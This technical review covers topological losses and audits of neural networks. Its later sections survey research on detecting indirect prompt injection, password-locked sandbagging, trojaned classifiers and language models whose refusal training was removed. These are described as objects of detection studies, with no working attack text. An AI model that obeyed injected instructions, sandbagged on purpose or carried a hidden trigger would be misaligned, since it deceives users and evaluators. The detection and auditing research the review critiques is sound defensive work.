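Researchers who add topological terms to language models usually do so late, while adapting a model that someone has already trained on a large body of text. The adaptation often has two stages. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a prompt with a reference answer and raises the probability of each token of that answer, given the tokens before it. Preference optimisation uses two answers to the same prompt, one of which a judge preferred. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

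$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before this stage, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Lowering this loss makes the preferred answer $y^+$ more likely relative to the rejected answer $y^-$. Both stages score only the probabilities of tokens, so any arrangement of activations that produces the right probabilities is equally good.

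### Trajectory Topology Loss

Pan, Xu and Peng (2026), in *Topology-Enhanced Alignment for Large Language Models*, add a term on the activations at each stage. Their term for supervised fine-tuning, the Trajectory Topology Loss, uses three vectors for each example $i$:

- $p_i$, the average last-layer activation over the prompt's tokens;
- $m_i$, the average last-layer activation over the answer's tokens, while the model reads the reference answer;
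- $a_i$, the average input embedding of the reference answer's tokens, meaning the vectors the model looks up before its first layer.

A batch of $B$ examples gives a joint cloud of $2B$ points, the $p_i$ and the $a_i$. The program builds the minimum spanning tree of this cloud and keeps the edges that join a prompt to an answer, which Pan and colleagues call bridges. Writing $\mathcal B$ for the set of bridges, the loss is

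$$L_{\text{topo}}=\frac1{|\mathcal B|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal B}\big[1-\cos(a_j-p_i,\;m_i-p_i)\big],$$

and training adds it to the ordinary loss with weight $\lambda$. It is zero when the step from each bridged prompt to the model's own answer state points along the bridge, however long that step is. The idea is that bridges mark the places where the region of prompts first meets the region of answers as the scale grows.

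A bridge does not have to connect a prompt to its own answer. If three prompts lie at $(0,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,5)$, with answers at $(5,0)$, $(4,2)$ and $(4.5,5)$, the tree joins the prompts to each other with edges of length 2 and 3, joins the answers with edges of length 2.24 and 3.04, and needs only one bridge, of length 4. The baselines that Pan and colleagues tested use different targets.

| Rule | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
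|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer | answer 1 | answer 2 | answer 3 |
| Nearest answer | answer 2 | answer 2 | answer 3 |
| Bridge | none | answer 2 | none |

### Results on Qwen and Llama

The main experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on UltraChat, a dataset of multi-turn conversations. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights fixed. The reward-model score is an automatic prediction of human preference. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge preferred the answer from the model trained with the extra loss over the answer from the model trained without it.

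| Target | Reward-model score | Win rate | Instruction following | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 64.2 | – | 68.5 | 0.45 |
| Random answer | 64.6 | 50.8% | 68.9 | 0.44 |
| Own answer | 66.1 | 53.2% | 69.8 | 0.41 |
| Nearest answer | 66.8 | 55.6% | 70.5 | 0.40 |
| Bridge | 67.8 | 58.4% | 71.8 | 0.38 |

Nearest-answer targets, which require no spanning tree, produce 2.6 points of the 3.6-point gain in reward-model score, so the bridges account for at most 1.0 point.

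On prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human preference judgements, the reward-model score rose from 62.1 to 65.4 without further training. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct in place of Qwen, the score rose from 61.2 to 64.1 on UltraChat, with a win rate of 54.2%. Pan and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of targets on Llama, so the Llama result supports the loss as a whole but not specifically using a tree as the target.

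The weight $\lambda$ matters about as much as the choice of target. The bridge results above use $\lambda=0.2$. The score is 66.5 at $\lambda=0.1$ and 66.9 at $\lambda=0.4$, so halving the weight lowers the score more than switching from bridges to nearest answers does. Pan and colleagues report this sweep only for bridges, and a different weight might suit the other targets better.

They also describe three kinds of failure. On prompts far from the training data, the loss sometimes pulled the answer towards a common cluster of training answers and made it less specific. In rare cases, strong regularisation made answers to very different prompts more alike in style. Both are plausible side effects of using one prompt's answer as a target for another. In the preference stage, poorly defined topics led to generic or overcautious answers.

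### Does the spanning tree do the work?

This loss uses topology to select targets but does not optimise the topology itself. The formula contains no births or deaths, and the program detaches the cloud from the gradient calculation before computing distances, so no derivative flows through the tree. The distribution of cosines shows that training aligned the model's steps with the bridges, but Pan and colleagues do not report whether the persistence diagram changed.

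The joint cloud is hard to interpret because its two halves come from opposite ends of the network. Input embeddings are often much shorter vectors than last-layer activations. Suppose that every prompt vector has length 100 and every answer vector has length 1. This would have three consequences:

1. Seen from a prompt, all answers lie in nearly the same direction, within about 1.2 degrees of each other. The choice of answer hardly changes the target.
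2. Every prompt is between 99 and 101 from every answer. If the prompts are all less than 99 from each other, the tree has a single bridge and the loss acts on one prompt per batch. If they are all more than 101 apart, every prompt attaches directly to its nearest answer, and the bridges coincide with the nearest-answer targets.
3. The program computes distances in bfloat16, a number format that rounds values between 64 and 128 to multiples of 0.5. The prompt–answer distances then take at most five values, and the order in which the program lists tied edges helps decide which bridge it keeps.

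Pan and colleagues do not report the lengths of the vectors or the number of bridges in a typical batch. In their ablation, the scores for random answers and own answers differ by 1.5 points. This difference suggests that the lengths may be less extreme, because otherwise the two kinds of answer would give almost the same training signal. The other explanation is that scores vary by that much between training runs.

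The experiments cannot rule this out, since each setting was run only once. Pan and colleagues estimated confidence intervals by resampling the test prompts and found the improvements statistically significant, but these intervals don't account for variation between training runs. Confirming a one-point advantage for bridges over nearest answers would require several training runs with different random seeds.

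Even a repeatable advantage would not show why bridges help. Using bridges changes both which answer is a prompt's target and how many prompts have a target. The loss averages over bridges, so each bridge gets more weight in a batch with few of them. A comparison that keeps only the shortest nearest-answer edges, in the same number as the bridges, would separate these effects.

The point clouds are also small for a method meant to capture global structure. Each update used 128 examples across eight GPUs, or at most 16 per GPU. Unless the GPUs exchanged vectors, each tree connected at most 32 points.

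### Topological Preference Optimization

The default loss for the preference stage uses no homology, despite its name. Topological Preference Optimization works as follows:

1. Group the HH-RLHF prompts into 50 clusters and have a strong language model name the topic of each.
2. For each topic $t$, write descriptions such as "a helpful, harmless, high-quality answer" about it, and their opposites. Embed them with a separate sentence-embedding model, and average the differences to get a vector $u_t$.
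3. For each preference pair, take the average activations of the two answers at the fourth layer from the end, normalise them, and subtract the rejected one from the preferred one. Call the result $\Delta h$.
4. Add $1-\cos(\Delta h,Pu_t)$ to the DPO loss, where $P$ is a trainable matrix that maps sentence embeddings into the model's activation space.

The weight of this term adapts to the relative size of the two losses and stays below 0.5.

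The trainable matrix $P$ weakens the connection to the topic descriptions. Fifty vectors in a space of several hundred dimensions are generally linearly independent, so for any 50 directions there is a $P$ that maps the vectors to them. Training can therefore lower the loss by turning each target towards the differences $\Delta h$ that the model already has. The loss then only pushes pairs on the same topic to differ in the same direction. Replacing the $u_t$ with random vectors would test whether their meaning matters.

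A second variant, Topo-TPO, does use a spanning tree. It combines the preferred and rejected answers in a batch into one point cloud, keeps only the tree edges that join a rejected answer to a preferred one, and aligns these edges with the topic directions. An edge may connect answers to different prompts. In the results below, RewardBench measures how often a model ranks the better of two answers higher, and AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

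| Method | RewardBench | AlpacaEval win rate | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 52.1% | 90.2% |
| One hand-made direction | 85.1 | 52.8% | 90.5% |
| One learned direction | 85.8 | 53.5% | 91.2% |
| Topic directions, fixed weight | 86.3 | 54.2% | 91.8% |
| Topic directions, adaptive weight | 87.2 | 55.4% | 93.5% |
| Topo-TPO | 87.4 | 55.6% | 94.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from the parts of the method that don't use a tree. Topo-TPO adds 0.2 points on RewardBench, no more than the difference between using activations from the second-to-last and fourth-to-last layers. On Llama, the version without homology raised harmlessness from 89.4% to 92.1%.

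Combining the Trajectory Topology Loss with the default preference loss gave 88.1 on RewardBench and 94.5% harmlessness on Qwen. Some of these figures are uncertain because 87.2 appears as a RewardBench score in one of the paper's tables and as a reward-model score in another.

### Measured overhead

Pan and colleagues timed the spanning-tree step at four micro-batch sizes, the number of examples a processor handles at once.

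| Micro-batch | Tree computation | Whole training step | Share of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.008 s | 0.42 s | 1.9% |
| 16 | 0.015 s | 0.44 s | 3.4% |
| 32 | 0.038 s | 0.47 s | 8.1% |
| 64 | 0.112 s | 0.58 s | 19.3% |

The number of distances grows with the square of the micro-batch size, from 120 at size 8 to 8,128 at size 64. In a separate comparison, overheads were 4.7% for the Trajectory Topology Loss, 7.7% for the default preference loss and 10.9% for Topo-TPO.

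These percentages probably overstate the overhead in a normal training run. The separate comparison lists 3,200 tokens per second and 0.45 seconds per step for ordinary fine-tuning, or 1,440 tokens per step. Unless the two figures refer to different hardware, 32 examples per step would average 45 tokens each, far too few for multi-turn conversations. Longer texts slow the training step but not the tree computation, which always receives one vector per prompt and one per answer.

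In *Topological Steering*, Guérand and Nguyen (2026) argue that topological penalties stalled because computing them while training large models was too slow and took too much memory. This is reasonable for losses on loops in large point clouds, but the measured overhead is modest for connected components in batches of this size.

### Soft prompts

*Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* applies a loss to the trainable vectors of a soft prompt, which are parameters and not activations, while the language model itself stays frozen. Its study of how soft prompts change during training relies on persistence diagrams, but its loss contains none. One part penalises the variance of smoothed nearest-neighbour distances. The other, meant to control loops, is

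$$L_{H_1}=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big[c_1\max(0,\delta-D_{ij})^2+c_2\max(0,D_{ij}-\zeta)^2\Big],$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the distance between vectors $i$ and $j$. It pushes apart pairs closer than $\delta$ and pulls together pairs further apart than $\zeta$, whether or not they belong to a loop.

Another problem with the printed formulas is that the smoothed minimum for each vector includes its zero distance to itself, so the supposed nearest-neighbour distance can never be positive. The thresholds $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weighted averages over all distances, again including the zeros. As the weighting becomes sharper, $\delta$ approaches zero, $\zeta$ approaches the largest distance, and both forces vanish. The code may exclude the self-distances, which would fix the nearest-neighbour distance, but the forces between different vectors would still vanish in this limit.

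The loss also fits poorly with the observations that motivated it. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the average persistence of components across training, but the loss equalises nearest-neighbour distances rather than increasing them. The correlation may also reflect only that both quantities rise during training.

In the accuracy tests, each task had ten training examples and 100 test questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small model Gemma-2B-IT scored 14.2% with an ordinary soft prompt, 16.5% with a plain penalty on pairwise distances and 20.5% with the new loss. The new loss beat the plain penalty in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, by 1.9 to 4.0 percentage points. This consistency is some evidence for the loss, but the standard error of a single score near 20% on 100 questions is about 4 points. A score such as 20.5% cannot come from one pass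 over 100 questions, and the paper does not explain how the scores were averaged.

The loss also sped up training. On one GSM8K example, Gemma needed 154 iterations without the loss to answer reliably, 132 with the nearest-neighbour part, 115 with the attraction and repulsion part, and 88 with both. Setting the loss weight to ten times the default prevented convergence. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of topology, since both parts of the loss act on ordinary distances.

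### Choosing which matrices to train

*TopoTuner* (Erol, Hariprashad et al., 2026) leaves the training loss unchanged and uses topology to decide which weights to freeze. It treats the rows of each attention matrix, which helps control how the model combines information from different tokens, as a point cloud and computes the cloud's $H_0$ diagram before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The Wasserstein distance between the two diagrams is the matrix's topological drift. When the same model is later fine-tuned on another task, *TopoTuner* freezes the three matrices with the highest drift in each of two types, on the theory that freezing the matrices that change most reduces overfitting.

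TopoTuner was more accurate than LoRA in seven of nine combinations of model and task, but by less than 0.4 percentage points in five of those seven. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, two other methods of partial training were much more accurate than TopoTuner with Llama and Mistral but less accurate with Qwen. With Llama-3.1-8B, TopoTuner classified 83.6% of reviews correctly, compared with 95.3% and 95.0% for the other two.

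The most informative control ranks matrices by how much their individual weights changed, without any topology. Erol and colleagues ran it on GSM8K, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Frozen matrices | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three highest per type, topological drift | 59.33 | 87.62 | 52.87 |
| Three highest per type, weight change | 59.73 | 87.33 | 53.90 |
| Best setting, topological drift | 61.17 | 87.62 | 54.31 |
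| Best setting, weight change | 61.17 | 87.43 | 53.96 |

With three matrices per type, the setting TopoTuner uses for new tasks, the simpler ranking is better on two of the three models. The best settings are tied or differ by less than 0.4 points. On Mistral, freezing the matrices with the lowest drift beat freezing those with the highest at every budget tested, contradicting the paper's claim that the high-drift strategy is consistently stronger. The results for new tasks do not include the weight-change ranking.

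Topology also determines very little of what happens in training. On Llama, the six selected matrices contain about 63 million weights, while about 608 million remain trainable and more than 7 billion are frozen for other reasons. TopoTuner took 20.4% less time than full fine-tuning on average, but on GSM8K the weight-change ranking was just as fast, so the speedup comes from training fewer weights. Computing the diagrams and their distances took about four minutes per saved checkpoint on ordinary processors, and is done only once, after the first fine-tuning run.

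### Losses that differentiate a diagram

The clearest example of a transformer trained with a loss on persistence diagrams is the multilingual text encoder in *Topological Alignment of Shared Vision-Language Embedding Space* (You, Kang and Jung, 2025). The method starts from CLIP, which maps images and English captions to vectors in a shared space. The multilingual encoder learns to give translated captions the same vectors as the English originals. The training loss includes a differentiable distance between the persistence diagrams of the two sets of vectors, and a separate penalty on differences between their pairwise distance matrices.

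They tested the encoders by matching photographs to 100 category names in 13 languages. The table gives the average percentage of photographs for which the correct name ranked first or in the top ten.

| Added loss | First, 1% of data | First, all data | Top ten, 1% of data | Top ten, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.21 | 50.72 | 67.90 | 84.93 |
| Distance matrices | 31.12 | 50.53 | 67.60 | 84.87 |
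| Diagrams | 30.45 | 50.73 | 68.26 | 85.73 |
| Both | 31.91 | 51.32 | 69.26 | 85.81 |

The diagram loss alone slightly improves the top-ten results, unlike the distance penalty, but it barely changes how often the correct name comes first. It may also be less topological than it appears. You and colleagues use the deaths of components and the births of loops to avoid building triangles. Every edge sets one or the other, so if the program counts even the loops that fill immediately, the two lists together contain the length of every edge. Matching the lists is then largely matching the distribution of distances, regardless of which captions they separate.

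As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to train a generative language model by backpropagating through a persistence diagram of its activations. Guérand and Nguyen use diagrams to choose groups of activations, from which they compute a vector to add while the trained model generates text. *TIPS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses topological summaries of a question's activations to find similar examples for the same purpose. Malhotra and colleagues measured diagrams during fine-tuning but did not include them in the loss. Researchers continue to propose new diagram losses, such as the one in *Persistent Cross Entropy* (Yeom and Jung, 2026) for transferring knowledge from one network to another.

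The computation required does not explain the gap for connected components. With 32 prompts and 32 answers, the tree that Pan and colleagues already build has 63 edges, and a true $H_0$ loss would only require differentiating the lengths of those edges. Comparing this loss with the cosine loss on the same model would show whether changing the diagram itself has any benefit.

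## What an audit of topology can show

Researchers have measured the topology of language models' activations far more often than they have trained it. A topological audit uses such a measurement to draw a conclusion about a trained model. For example, an auditor might infer from an unusually spread-out activation cloud that someone has hidden instructions in the model's inputs. This kind of inference has four premises:

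1. The measurement is reliable, so another sample of inputs or another reasonable choice of settings would give a similar result.
2. The measured shape reflects structure that the network uses to compute its output.
3. That structure bears on the behaviour the auditor cares about.
4. The link between shape and behaviour also holds for inputs and models that played no part in finding it.

A warning system can work even if the network does not use the measured structure, just as a doctor can diagnose a disease from a blood marker that does not cause it. The marker becomes useless once something changes it without changing the disease. A topological loss can undermine the warning system in the same way, because it can change the measured structure directly without changing the problem the system is meant to detect.

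### Sample, layer, distance and summary

The stability theorem covers small movements of the activations, but in high dimensions it gives no useful bound on the effect of drawing a new sample, so that effect has to be measured. Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, trained networks on data with some wrong labels and added up the persistences of the loops in their activations. Ranking 433 configurations by this total gave almost the same order with 300 activations as with 2,000 (rank correlation 0.973).

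A stable ranking does not make the values comparable between clouds of different sizes. Fay and colleagues tested whether their signature of attacks on language models, which includes fewer loops, also appears when people design the attacks to evade a detector. The clean cloud had 12 loops and the attack cloud had four. But the clean diagram listed 64 components and the attack diagram 50, and smaller clouds tend to have fewer loops. Writing style may also account for part of the difference, because a language model wrote the clean examples, whereas the attacks came from a public competition.

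The choice of layer can determine the result. In *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, Gogulapati (2026) trained 15 small networks on Fashion-MNIST with labels that were correct, shuffled once, or reshuffled every epoch. Each point is a neuron's incoming weights rather than an activation, but the measurement problems are the same. The table gives the sum of loop persistences, averaged over training and five seeds.

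| Cloud | Correct labels | Shuffled once | Reshuffled every epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, vectors scaled to length 1 | 4.36 | 2.74 | 2.58 |
| Layer 3, raw vectors | 1.31 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Layer 4, vectors scaled to length 1 | 5.22 | 5.13 | 4.12 |

Correct labels are associated with much more persistence than labels shuffled once in layer 3, but the difference is very small in layer 4. An auditor who tried every layer and reported only the most striking result would exaggerate the effect. Gogulapati avoided this by making layer 3 the main comparison regardless of how the plots looked.

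The choice of distance can affect the result as much as the choice of layer. On a version of CIFAR-10 with real annotators' mistakes, Sun and colleagues found a correlation of 0.936 between the share of wrong labels and the persistence of activations scaled to length 1. With raw Euclidean distances, the correlation was only 0.302 and not statistically significant.

Different summaries of the same process can change in opposite directions. In 10 of 12 small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, Sun and colleagues found that the summed persistence of loops fell as the networks began to generalise. Tang and colleagues had found that the most prominent loop grew during the same transition. These results can both be true if one large loop grows while many small ones disappear. The two groups also measured different vectors, and only Tang and colleagues normalised them.

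Projecting activations onto a plane before computing homology is a more serious mistake than choosing an unusual distance, because it can create or destroy features. A coil spring seen from one end looks like a ring, although the wire has no loop, and a ring seen edge-on looks like a line. When Sun and colleagues illustrate loops in a 64-dimensional layer, they compute them in all 64 dimensions and project only to draw them.

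### Activation scale

A difference in raw persistence may reflect only longer activation vectors. To test this within single networks, Sun and colleagues gave random labels to a quarter or half of the CIFAR-10 training images, trained a ResNet-18, and compared 300 images whose labels were wrong with 300 whose labels were correct. The table shows how many times larger each measure was for the wrongly labelled images after 50 epochs, using medians over eight seeds.

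| Measure | A quarter relabelled | Half relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Summed loop persistence | 1.29 | 1.37 |
| Summed loop persistence ÷ summed component persistence | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| Summed loop persistence ÷ diameter of the cloud | 1.44 | 1.46 |
| Number of loops | 1.24 | 1.36 |

The last three measures do not change when every activation is multiplied by the same number, so scale alone does not explain the difference. The difference was absent at epoch 10. At epoch 50, the network still predicted the original label for 71–79% of the wrongly labelled images and the assigned wrong label for only 7–11%. The activations therefore showed an effect of the wrong labels that was mostly not visible in the predictions.

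The average length of the activation vectors, however, is a much simpler measure and works better for estimating how many labels are wrong. Sun and colleagues fitted a straight line from each measure at epoch 10 to the noise setting, separately for five combinations of dataset and network. Average length explained a mean of 93.6% of the variance, compared with 90.8% for raw loop persistence. When they scaled the activations to length 1, loop persistence explained only 60.6%. Much of raw persistence's predictive power therefore came from scale, which an auditor can measure without topology.

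### Does the network use the shape?

A network usually processes each input separately, so it has no access to the cloud of activations as a whole. It can use a loop only through later layers that respond to where an input's activation lies along it. A loop may extend in directions that later layers ignore and then have no effect on the output.

Ordinary geometry can account for part of what persistent homology finds. For both correctly and wrongly labelled images, Sun and colleagues generated random Gaussian clouds with the same spread in each direction as the real classes, then measured how much more persistence the real activations had. This excess did not differ detectably between the two groups. The wrongly labelled images may therefore have more persistence simply because their classes spread out differently, without any special arrangement into loops.

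Sun and colleagues also tried a toy problem with two clusters and wrong labels near the boundary between them. Over 20 seeds, the longest-lived loops did not contain more mislabelled points than expected by chance. This result does not support the intuitive explanation that extra loops form because the network bends its representation around mislabelled points.

Gogulapati tested whether topology adds information to ordinary measurements. A classifier had to identify which of the three kinds of labels a network was learning, using data from the network's first five epochs. It was right 60.0% of the time with topological features, 66.7% with ordinary ones such as vector lengths, pairwise distances and loss, and 60.0% with both. Guessing would give 33.3%. The difference between 60.0% and 66.7% is one network out of 15, and each round had 1,090 topological features but only 12 networks to train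 on. The experiment is too small to show that topology is useless, but it provides no evidence that topology adds anything.

Malhotra and colleagues report some evidence to the contrary. At the start of their fine-tuning runs, the cloud's centre, variance and average pairwise distance all changed rapidly. In Gemma-3-1B, changes in the centre and variance had fallen to their baseline by about step 35, while the distance between successive $H_1$ diagrams was still elevated.

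This may mean that the shape continued to reorganise, but it could also result from small, unrelated movements of many activations. These movements largely cancel in an average, whereas the Wasserstein distance adds up the changes they cause in hundreds of short-lived loops. Adding random movements of the same size to a fixed cloud would show how much of the remaining distance they can produce.

### Detecting attacks on language models

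Fay and colleagues ran the largest study linking the topology of activations to a security problem. Their main experiment concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model reads on a user's behalf. They used more than 62,000 clean and poisoned inputs and six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

Poisoned inputs generally gave more widely spaced activations with fewer loops, which appeared later and lasted longer. In Mistral 7B, for instance, activations from clean inputs had about 119 more loops than those from poisoned inputs at layer 8 and 166 more at layer 32. But in the last layer of the smallest model, Phi-3-mini, activations from poisoned inputs had 136 more loops, and in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 the direction of the difference varied between layers.

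A simple classifier using a selection of the 41 summary numbers perfectly distinguished clean from poisoned clouds in every model and layer tested. Fay and colleagues compare this with linear classifiers on Mistral's raw activations, which scored 87.0% to 99.5% at layer 1 and at least 99.5% from layer 8 onwards.

This comparison favours topology, because the linear classifiers classified one input at a time, while each topological summary came from 4,096 inputs of the same kind. If a classifier correctly classifies 87% of the inputs of each kind and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 100 inputs is wrong less than once in $10^{17}$ cases. The linear classifiers also solve a more useful problem, because someone defending a model needs to know which input is poisoned, and real attacks arrive mixed with ordinary requests.

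Perfect accuracy on test clouds is also weak evidence that the link holds on new inputs, because almost every input in a test cloud also appears in a training cloud. Each layer has 128 subsets of 4,096 activations, drawn from about 62,000 inputs, so each input appears in about eight subsets on average. Splitting the inputs into training and test sets before drawing the subsets would be a proper test.

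The labels also describe only the input, and the model may obey a hidden instruction, refuse it or ignore it. Fay and colleagues separated these cases with a non-topological measure of how evenly neighbouring activations spread in different directions. In the middle layers, this measure was higher than for clean inputs when the model obeyed or ignored the instruction, and lower when it refused. A higher value therefore does not show that an attack worked. Poisoned inputs also contain extra text, so a control with harmless text of the same length would show how much of the topological difference comes from the attack.

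Their second experiment concerns sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 3,347 questions to answer correctly when the prompt contained a password and incorrectly otherwise. The topological classifier again separated the two conditions perfectly, although the inputs also differed because only one condition included the password.

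The direction of the difference was less consistent than with prompt injection. In Llama, loops appeared later without the password at all five layers measured. In Mistral, this was true at layers 1 and 8, but from layer 16 onwards loops appeared later with the password, by 14.6 units at layer 32. An auditor who had learned from prompt injection that late loops indicate a problem would pick the wrong condition in Mistral's later layers. These results support a consistent signature mainly for prompt injection, although Fay and colleagues describe one across both kinds of attack.

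### Tracking alignment training

When Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned their four models towards helpfulness, harmlessness or a mixture, the $H_1$ diagrams changed most near the start of training. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and objective, this early concentration was significantly stronger than when they shuffled the checkpoints.

The changes in topology were a poor guide to whether a model would refuse harmful requests. Three of the models started without instruction training, and their refusal rates stayed at about 2–3% even as their topology changed. Only Phi-3-mini, which had already had instruction training, showed a visible change in refusal rate, to 8–40% after fine-tuning. The refusal test used 60 prompts, so 2–3% means one or two refusals. A more sensitive measure showed that the models' next-token probabilities changed, and this change peaked at the same checkpoint as the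 topology change or one checkpoint later.

The direction of the topological change also depended on the model. The entropy of the $H_0$ persistences fell in the three base models and rose in Phi-3-mini. This entropy is hard to interpret on its own, because a random Gaussian cloud gives about 5.07, the maximum for 160 points ($\ln 159$). Values near this limit show only that the edges of the minimum spanning tree have similar lengths, which is normal for random points in high dimensions.

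During the first steps of training, an auditor could not identify the developer's objective from the topology. With three seeds per objective, the differences between objectives were no larger than expected by chance in any of the three models tested ($p$ between 0.92 and 0.998). Larger differences appeared by the end of training, but they come from one full run per objective, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the objective from ordinary variation between runs.

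### Trojaned networks

The best evidence that topology can add something to a simpler measurement comes from image classifiers. An attacker can plant a trojan in a classifier by adding a small mark, the trigger, to some training images and giving them a wrong label. The classifier then works normally except on images that contain the trigger. In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for traces of trojans in the correlations between neurons.

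Zheng and colleagues use neurons instead of inputs as the points in their filtration. The distance between two neurons is $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their activations, so neurons that respond to the same inputs are close together. They trained 70 clean and 70 trojaned networks on MNIST. In the trojaned networks, components merged at smaller distances on average, and the most persistent loop lasted longer. This loop often contained a direct link between an early and a late layer. They interpret this link as a short cut from the neurons that recognise the trigger to those that determine the prediction.

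Their detector needs only a few clean images for each network. It changes these images slightly, one pixel or small patch at a time, records how the neurons respond, and computes 12 topological features. A small classifier, trained on networks known to be clean or trojaned, then labels the network as one or the other. The detector's score is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random trojaned network above a random clean one.

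On four sets of networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, the AUC was between 0.89 and 0.97. For ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, it was 0.97, compared with 0.81 for a classifier that used the correlations directly, a kind of baseline that most topological audits lack.

The detector did less well on networks from a public competition, with an AUC of 0.87 for ResNets and 0.69 for DenseNets. Another method was slightly more accurate on the DenseNets, at 63% compared with 62%. All the trojans in the first four sets had triggers of the same shape, while the competition used randomly generated polygons. The detector also needs many labelled networks of a similar kind, which are easy to produce for small image classifiers but very expensive to produce for large language models.

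### A simpler check for altered safety training

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) addresses a typical auditing problem without using topology. People often modify openly available language models so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Messenger's method gives a model 16 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as instructions for building a bomb and for building a birdhouse. It finds the direction between the average activations for the harmful and harmless requests, then measures how far apart the two groups are along it, in standard deviations.

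Messenger tested 14 models and recorded how often each complied with 20 harmful requests. Models with greater separation tended to comply less often, with a correlation of −0.546 ($p=0.043$). Five of the 14 models derive from Llama 3.1 8B, so they are not independent and the $p$-value is probably too low. When Messenger set the thresholds using 13 models and classified the remaining one, the result matched that model's label in 10 of 14 cases. The table includes some of the most informative results.

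| Model | Separation | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 4.66 | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, refusals removed by editing | 4.54 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, original | 5.67 | 57% |
| DarkIdol, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5.45 | 97% |
| Dolphin 2.9, trained on data without refusals | 1.32 | 95% |

The method easily detects Dolphin but misses the edited Gemma and DarkIdol. Comparing the edited Gemma's direction with the original model's does reveal the edit. The same comparison still misses DarkIdol, whose separation is at least 4.0 at every layer Messenger examined. Similar geometry in the middle of the network therefore does not guarantee similar behaviour.

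Persistence diagrams also contain no information about direction, which is what exposed the edited Gemma. They might detect other changes, and measuring them on the same 14 models would be a useful comparison, but any benefit would have to justify the extra computation. Messenger's scan takes 10 to 40 seconds per model, whereas Fay and colleagues needed about 50 minutes on four data-centre GPUs to measure five layers of one model.

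### From correlation to intervention

A diagram may correlate with a behaviour because the shape contributes to the behaviour, because training changes both independently, or because a property of the inputs, such as their length, affects both. More observations of the same kind will not settle which explanation is right, so researchers have to change something and see what follows.

*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this than the observational studies do. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, and the effect depends strongly on the layer where the vector is added. The vector is usually the average difference between activations for pairs of contrasting examples. Nguyen and colleagues treat these differences as a point cloud, compute its total $H_0$ persistence at each layer, and steer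 at the layers with the highest values.

They tested the method on five models, steering at one, two or three layers, and compared it with an existing way of choosing layers. They report that the topological choice worked better in 10 of 15 cases, with one tie. But in their results table, this count matches the results for a variant that first scales every difference to length 1. The original score did better in seven cases, tied in one and did worse in seven. Even a clear advantage would show only that topology helps predict where steering works, because the intervention adds a vector and does not target the cloud's topology.

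Sun and colleagues report that weight decay and label smoothing, which makes a classifier's targets less certain, lowered persistence, while training guided by topology raised it. Test accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with persistence. This is evidence against treating high or low persistence as good in itself, although each intervention also changes other properties of the network.

A more specific test would change one topological feature in a trained network and leave the weights alone:

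1. Choose a prominent loop in one layer's activations for a fixed set of inputs.
2. Move the activations along the gradient that reduces the loop's persistence.
3. Pass each moved activation through the remaining layers and record the change in the output.
4. Repeat with movements of the same size in random directions, and with movements that change the cloud's spread but keep the loop.

If removing the loop harms performance much more than the control movements do, the later layers probably depend on the structure that forms the loop. Modular addition would be a good first case, because its answers are easy to check and a prominent loop appears as the network learns to generalise.

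### What a developer should disclose

If a developer has used a topological loss, an auditor needs enough information to repeat the measurement and to judge how much it depends on the developer's choices.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Layer | Which layer, whether before or after normalisation, and which token or average of tokens supplies the vector |
| Inputs | The exact inputs, and the number and size of any subsets |
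| Distance | The distance used, any centring or rescaling, and the number format |
| Summary | The filtration, its scale convention, the dimensions of homology, any cutoffs and the exact formula |
| λ | Its value throughout training, the other values tried and the reason for the final choice |
| Seeds | The seeds for initial weights, data order and subsampling, with results for every run |

Gogulapati's study is a good model for such a record. It lists the software versions, the 22 checkpoints, the neurons sampled and the seeds for each source of randomness. It also reports that 282 of 26,100 comparisons between diagrams are missing because the diagrams exceeded the program's limit on loops. Nearly all of these are from the first two checkpoints, so an auditor who did not know they were missing might misinterpret the apparent rate of change early in training.

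The number of seeds limits what a study can show. Gogulapati compared conditions with an exact test, for which the smallest possible $p$-value with $n$ paired seeds is $2/2^n$. With five seeds this is 0.0625, so no result could reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however clear the difference. After correcting for its seven comparisons, the study would need at least nine seeds.

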